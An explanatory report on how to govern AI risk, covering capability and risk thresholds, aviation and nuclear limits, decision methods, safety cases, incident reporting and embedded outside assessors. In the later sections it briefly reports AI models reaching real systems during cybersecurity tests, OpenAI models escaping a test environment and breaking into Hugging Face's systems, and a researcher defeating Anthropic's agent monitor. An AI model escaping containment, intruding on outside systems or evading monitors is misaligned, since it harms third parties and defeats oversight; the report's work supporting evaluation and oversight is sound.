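Companies' own frameworks sort AI systems directly by what they can do, using capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

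A model's capabilities indicate its potential for harm more directly than the computation used to train it, and a capability threshold applies to small models as well as large ones. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to the rules for general-purpose models, uses both measures. The amount of computation determines which developers have to assess systemic risk, and those who follow the code then define risk tiers mainly by capability. The code calls for "state of the art" risk-modelling methods, but Jackson and colleagues observe that it does not define them and that experts do not agree on what they are.

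Capability thresholds depend on tests that can show a model is still below them. Models have outgrown benchmarks outside biology too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that by early 2026 models were outgrowing even METR's suite of long software tasks. Without a hard enough test, a company has to either apply the safeguards without knowing whether they are needed or rely on its own staff's judgement.

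### How aviation and nuclear limits differ

A company that sets a capability threshold has not stated how much risk it accepts. Aviation regulators set numerical limits on how often failures may happen, with stricter limits for more severe failures. A failure that greatly reduces the crew's ability to cope, for example by increasing their workload, may happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight-hours. The limit is once in 10 million flight-hours for a failure that seriously or fatally injures a few people, and once in a billion for one that would probably destroy the aircraft.

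European guidance explains where the last figure came from. Older airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million flight-hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it and divided the allowed rate equally among them, which gives each failure a limit of one per billion flight-hours. An engineer who disagrees with this limit can challenge the accident record or the assumed number of failures.

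British nuclear regulators set one level above which a risk is unacceptable and a lower one below which it is broadly acceptable. If a risk falls between the two, the operator must keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. The regulators set these levels separately for the danger to each individual and the danger of a large disaster. For the death of one person living near the plant, the levels are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year. For accidents that kill 100 people or more, they are stricter, at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year.

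Company frameworks for AI usually specify, at most, how severe a harm must be to count. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would be ten times California's threshold but too small to meet OpenAI's definition. Neither California's law nor OpenAI's framework states how likely such an event is allowed to be. A company with a million anonymous users and one that serves 200 vetted laboratories could adopt the same capability threshold and accept very different risks.

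AI companies could not simply copy the aviation limit, because a company that promised a one in a billion chance of catastrophe per hour of use could not show that it had kept the promise.

### Deriving one threshold from the other

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because they state directly how much harm is too much, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore suggest that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

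For example, suppose a company decides that its model may add no more than $20 million a year to the expected damage from extortion by small criminal gangs. The gangs make 2,000 attempts a year, 1% of them succeed, and each success does $1 million in damage. An increase of one percentage point would mean 20 more successes and $20 million more damage, so the model may raise the success rate to 2% at most. The company then asks experts what the success rate would be if gangs had a model with a given score on a set of hacking exercises.

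| Score on the exercises | Estimated success rate | Added damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.3% | $6 million |
| 60% | 1.9% | $18 million |
| 80% | 3% | $40 million |

The company would set its capability threshold at a score of about 60%. If the gangs made 4,000 attempts a year, the same $20 million would allow a success rate of only 1.5%, and the threshold would have to fall to between 40% and 60%. Someone who thinks the threshold is too low or too high can challenge the $20 million, the number of attempts or the experts' estimates. Outsiders could not examine any of these if the company published only the threshold.

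The derived threshold is only as reliable as the estimates in the table, which have all the weaknesses of quantitative risk models. But a company that picks a capability threshold directly is also guessing how ability relates to harm, and nobody else can see the guess. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ultimately set the risk thresholds. This seems right, since the people an attack would harm have no say in a company's framework. If estimates become more reliable, Koessler and colleagues would let risk thresholds guide decisions more directly.

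### The case for crude categories

Fry describes how sorting by risk spread in Britain in the 1990s, when policymakers saw a crisis of over-regulation. It was meant to let regulators with too little time and money concentrate on the worst dangers, and to leave other businesses with fewer rules to follow. Risk categories can serve this purpose without measuring risk precisely, as long as they direct attention better than chance or habit would.

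Crude rules are also predictable and enforceable. Police can measure speed and drivers know the limit in advance, even though a driver at 55 kilometres an hour may be safer than a tired one at 45. Similarly, a developer can estimate how much computation a model will need before paying for it, and a court can check the company's records. By contrast, two experts could argue about a detailed scenario for months, and the result might depend on how good the company's lawyers are.

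A more accurate method is worth its extra cost only if it prevents enough harm. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI systems are dangerous. Checking every system against a list costs €1,000 per system and identifies 70 of the dangerous ones, while assessing scenarios costs €50,000 per system and identifies 90. Assessing scenarios therefore costs €49 million more and identifies 20 more dangerous systems, or €2.45 million for each additional one. That expense is justified if a missed system would cause a disaster, but not if it would cause a few wrong refunds.

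This defence is stronger for some of the three ways of sorting than for others. A list of uses is predictable only if companies can tell whether their systems fall under it, and the appliedAI Institute could not tell for two systems in five. A count of operations is the clearest rule, but Kaplan's figures show that it now follows a model's ability only loosely. Capability thresholds reflect the danger more directly but are much less predictable, because a developer cannot know whether a model has crossed one until after training, and sometimes does not know even then.

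Fry argues that some AI technologies involve such deep uncertainty that sorting them by "risk" at all is misleading. Fry also argues that the choice of what counts as a risk tends to reflect dominant interests and leave out marginalised groups. Crude categories have the same problem, since people choose what goes on the lists. But omissions are easier to find in a published list than in a company's private calculation.

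Applying a cheap rule first and carefully assessing only the systems it flags saves money, but the assessment cannot catch systems the rule missed. If the list in the example flags 300 systems, assessing only those would cost €15 million instead of €50 million, but the 30 dangerous systems that are not on the list would not be assessed. Legislators therefore need a way to correct the rule. The Commission can add uses to the AI Act's high-risk list and change the limit on operations. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to update the definition of a frontier model, and Kaplan's disclosure makes the figure of 10²⁶ an obvious part to review first.

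## How can decisions be made when the risk cannot be measured well?

California can revise its definition of a frontier model every year, but legislators had to choose the first version before anyone knew how well it would work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this kind of problem the "evidence dilemma", because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

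### Act now or wait for evidence?

The best argument for waiting is that bad rules tend to last. Companies that have hired staff and bought software to comply with a rule may oppose changing it. An ineffective rule can also persuade people that somebody has dealt with the problem. Early rules can also be based on wrong expectations. Most experts, for example, overestimated how much the models would help the 153 novices in the laboratory trial.

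The argument for acting early is that AI may change faster than researchers can study it, and that some harms are irreversible. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year before. Within months, METR's figure for the Mythos preview was about six times as long. Waiting may also not give researchers the evidence they need, because companies hold much of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore recommends that policymakers set up reporting systems that generate evidence for researchers.

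An invented example shows where the two sides differ. A rule would cost companies $1 billion a year and completely prevent a harm that is either $10 billion a year or nothing. A study due in two years will settle which. If the harm is real, waiting for the study loses $18 billion ($20 billion of harm minus the rule's $2 billion cost). If there is no harm, acting now wastes $2 billion if legislators repeal the rule as soon as the study appears, or $20 billion if the rule stays in force for 20 years.

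The case for acting early is strongest for measures that are easy to undo. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A company can loosen such safeguards later if they prove unnecessary, but it cannot take back model weights it has published.

### Robust decision making

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making, a method for finding an option that works acceptably in many possible futures, instead of the best option for the most likely one. Analysts list the options and use a computer to simulate each one in hundreds or thousands of futures. When an option fails in some of them, the analysts look for what those futures have in common, change the option to deal with them, and run the simulation again.

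In a simple invented example, a company has to decide how to release a model without knowing how dangerous it is. The table shows the net benefit to society, in billions of dollars, in three possible futures.

| Option | Model is harmless | Somewhat dangerous | Very dangerous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 100 | 70 | −50 | 40 |
| Offer monitored access | 60 | 50 | −5 | 35 |
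| Do not release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Regret is the difference between an option's result and the best result available in the same future. For example, if the model is harmless, monitored access brings 60 and publishing would have brought 100, so the regret of monitored access is 40.

| Option | Model is harmless | Somewhat dangerous | Very dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
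| Offer monitored access | 40 | 20 | 5 | 40 |
| Do not release | 100 | 70 | 0 | 100 |

Publishing has the best average outcome, but monitored access has the smallest maximum regret. A company that cared only about the worst case would not release the model, since withholding it never leads to a loss.

Taking the average assumes that the three futures are equally likely, which is itself an estimate of probability. Analysts can instead work out how likely the worst future would have to be to change the decision. If the other two futures are equally likely, publishing has the highest expected benefit when the chance that the model is very dangerous is below 40%, and monitored access has the highest when that chance is between 40% and about 92%.

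The rule's main weakness is that its result depends on which options and futures people list. Suppose someone adds a fourth option, publishing the weights with every safeguard removed, which brings 120 if the model is harmless, 0 if it is somewhat dangerous and −300 if it is very dangerous. Its largest regret is 300, so nobody using this rule would choose it. But it raises the best result in the harmless future to 120, which increases the largest regret of monitored access to 60. The largest regret of publishing stays at 50, so publishing becomes the best choice under the rule. A company that wanted to publish could therefore change the result in its favor by adding a very bad option to the list.

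### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law often requires people to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The principle goes back to a 1949 court case over the death of a coal miner. Assessors start from established good practice, list the further precautions available, and adopt each one unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. British nuclear operators apply this method to risks between the two levels set by their regulators.

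A hospital could apply the principle without knowing how often its chatbot misses heart attacks. Suppose nurses could check every conversation that mentions chest pain for $300,000 a year, and doctors agree only that this would prevent between $150,000 and $2 million of harm. If the hospital considers a cost grossly disproportionate when it is more than three times the benefit, it must pay for the checks even if they prevent only $150,000 of harm, because the limit would then be $450,000. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would favor the checks at the top of the range but not at the bottom.

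Reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) works less well where good practice is unsettled. Ziosi and colleagues find little stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of advanced AI, and warn that some new safety practices may undermine established ones. Two companies with very different safeguards could therefore each claim to have done everything reasonable. Estimates of a precaution's benefit against an unprecedented disaster may also range from nothing to trillions of dollars, which would justify almost any decision. Even after a company has taken every reasonable precaution, the remaining risk may be too high.

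### Prohibitions

Officials can enforce a ban without estimating the probability of harm if they can recognise the banned conduct. Legislators define the banned use or outcome, decide on any exceptions, and provide for inspections and penalties. A city that bans its police from using live facial recognition does not have to work out how many people the software would misidentify. But the police also cannot use the software to find a missing child. And if the ban mentions only faces, they can still buy software that recognises people by how they walk.

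Banning an outcome is harder than banning a use. For example, a law might forbid AI models from ever helping anyone make a nerve agent. Read literally, it would ban nearly every capable model, because nearly all of them have some chance of helping if people ask often enough. A court could instead ask whether the developer had made the outcome unlikely enough, but it would then need a probability again. Bans work best on actions that inspectors can see and stop beforehand, such as connecting an AI system to the launch controls of nuclear weapons.

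### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a specific setting. The developer states the main claim, divides it into smaller claims that together imply it, gives evidence for each, and answers likely objections. A reviewer then looks for gaps. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988.

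For an AI agent that writes code, the main claim might be that it will not seriously damage any outside system during three months on a company's test network. The developer could support this with two smaller claims, that the agent cannot reach the internet and that staff would notice and stop any attempt within five minutes. The evidence would include the results of trying to connect to the internet from inside the network and of unannounced drills for staff. In the cybersecurity tests where Claude models got into real systems, the claim that they could not reach the internet was false. A reviewer who had asked for the results of a connection test might have discovered this in time.

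People who write safety cases usually want a particular conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had failed to identify the danger, and an official inquiry found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

Outside review can expose a weak argument. Anthropic publishes risk reports that resemble safety cases. In its February 2026 report, it argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) reviewed this argument using some confidential material and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This finding does not show that the risk was high.

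METR next examined Anthropic's August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could accept one claim and dispute another because the report's argument was in parts.

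### Monitoring and incident reports

Because of the evaluation gap, assessors have to keep checking a system after its release. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) concluded that evaluations alone cannot determine whether foundation models are safe, and that evaluations need to be used alongside incident reporting and monitoring. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) also argue for ongoing evaluation instead of occasional tests, and believe existing law already authorizes it.

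A useful incident report records what happened, whom it harmed, which version of the system was running and which safeguards failed. Investigators can use such reports to look for causes, and assessors can use them to replace guesses in their risk models with observed figures. But people report some harms much more often than others. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 people harmful advice about their medicines in a year. Most of them will never realise it, and perhaps 1% will report it. If the chatbot also insults 50 people, perhaps 80% will complain. The record then contains 10 cases of harmful advice and 40 insults, so insults look four times as common even though they are rarer and milder.

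Reporting bias can distort trends too. If the company makes reporting easier, the share of harmful advice that people report might rise from 1% to 3%. Even if the true number of cases fell from 1,000 to 600, the number of reports would rise from 10 to 18. A regulator who punished companies for each report would therefore give them a reason to make reporting difficult.

Comparing two separate records of harm can show roughly how many cases are missing from both. Biologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. Suppose a hospital finds 40 cases of harmful advice in its emergency records and 30 in a survey of patients, with 12 cases in both. The survey found 12 of the 40 emergency cases, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all cases, its 30 cases suggest a total of about 100. This assumes that the two records are independent. If dramatic cases are more likely to appear in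 both, the estimate will be too low. Checking a random sample of conversations avoids relying on reports, but a sample of practical size will usually miss very rare failures.

### Assessors inside the companies

Users cannot report what happens inside an AI company, where employees may use models that the public has never seen. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Inspectors already work on site in banking and nuclear power.

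The first such assessment took place at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

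The heads of both companies then promised outsiders employee-like access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions.

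In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research may publicly explain the limits of its work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the programme's access was much more restricted than chief executive Sam Altman had promised.

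Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of one of these agreements. The non-profit laboratory has six weeks, from early December, to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Its staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' written reasoning. OpenAI must approve the staff. It also decides whether to grant further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about unreleased models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce takes no payment and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and it plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

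Even generous access does not guarantee a useful assessment. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the results are useful. For example, an assessor might read 3,000 records drawn at random from 10 million and find no serious misconduct by AI agents. By the rule of three, there could be as many as 10,000 cases among the 10 million. If the company had chosen the 3,000 records, the assessor could not rely on that limit. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

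Outsiders also need to see enough of the evidence to judge the conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's help with research accounted for most of the acceleration. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

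A British parliamentary committee asked about the missing evidence. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide it because it was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The company's reason is plausible, but the committee has to trust METR's reading of the evidence without being able to check it.

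That trust depends partly on the evaluators' independence. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to keep editorial control and refuse any payment that depends on their findings. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the forum's more detailed standard does not cover recent employment or pending job offers. An evaluator might also soften a report in the hope of being invited back. These possible conflicts do not show that any evaluator has softened a report, but readers have more reason to worry about them when they cannot see the evidence behind the report.

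An independent assessor can still examine the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously and cover at least how internal agents are monitored, what limits are placed on them, and whether the models are aligned. They also want detailed public reports at least every three months, with evaluators stating whether any redactions affect the conclusions. No company has to meet these terms yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

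Another team with the same access could check METR's reasoning without making secrets public. The AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to give several organisations access and let them explain where they disagree. If two teams independently reached the same conclusion from the same confidential evidence, the parliamentary committee would have more reason to rely on that conclusion, even though it could not check the evidence itself.
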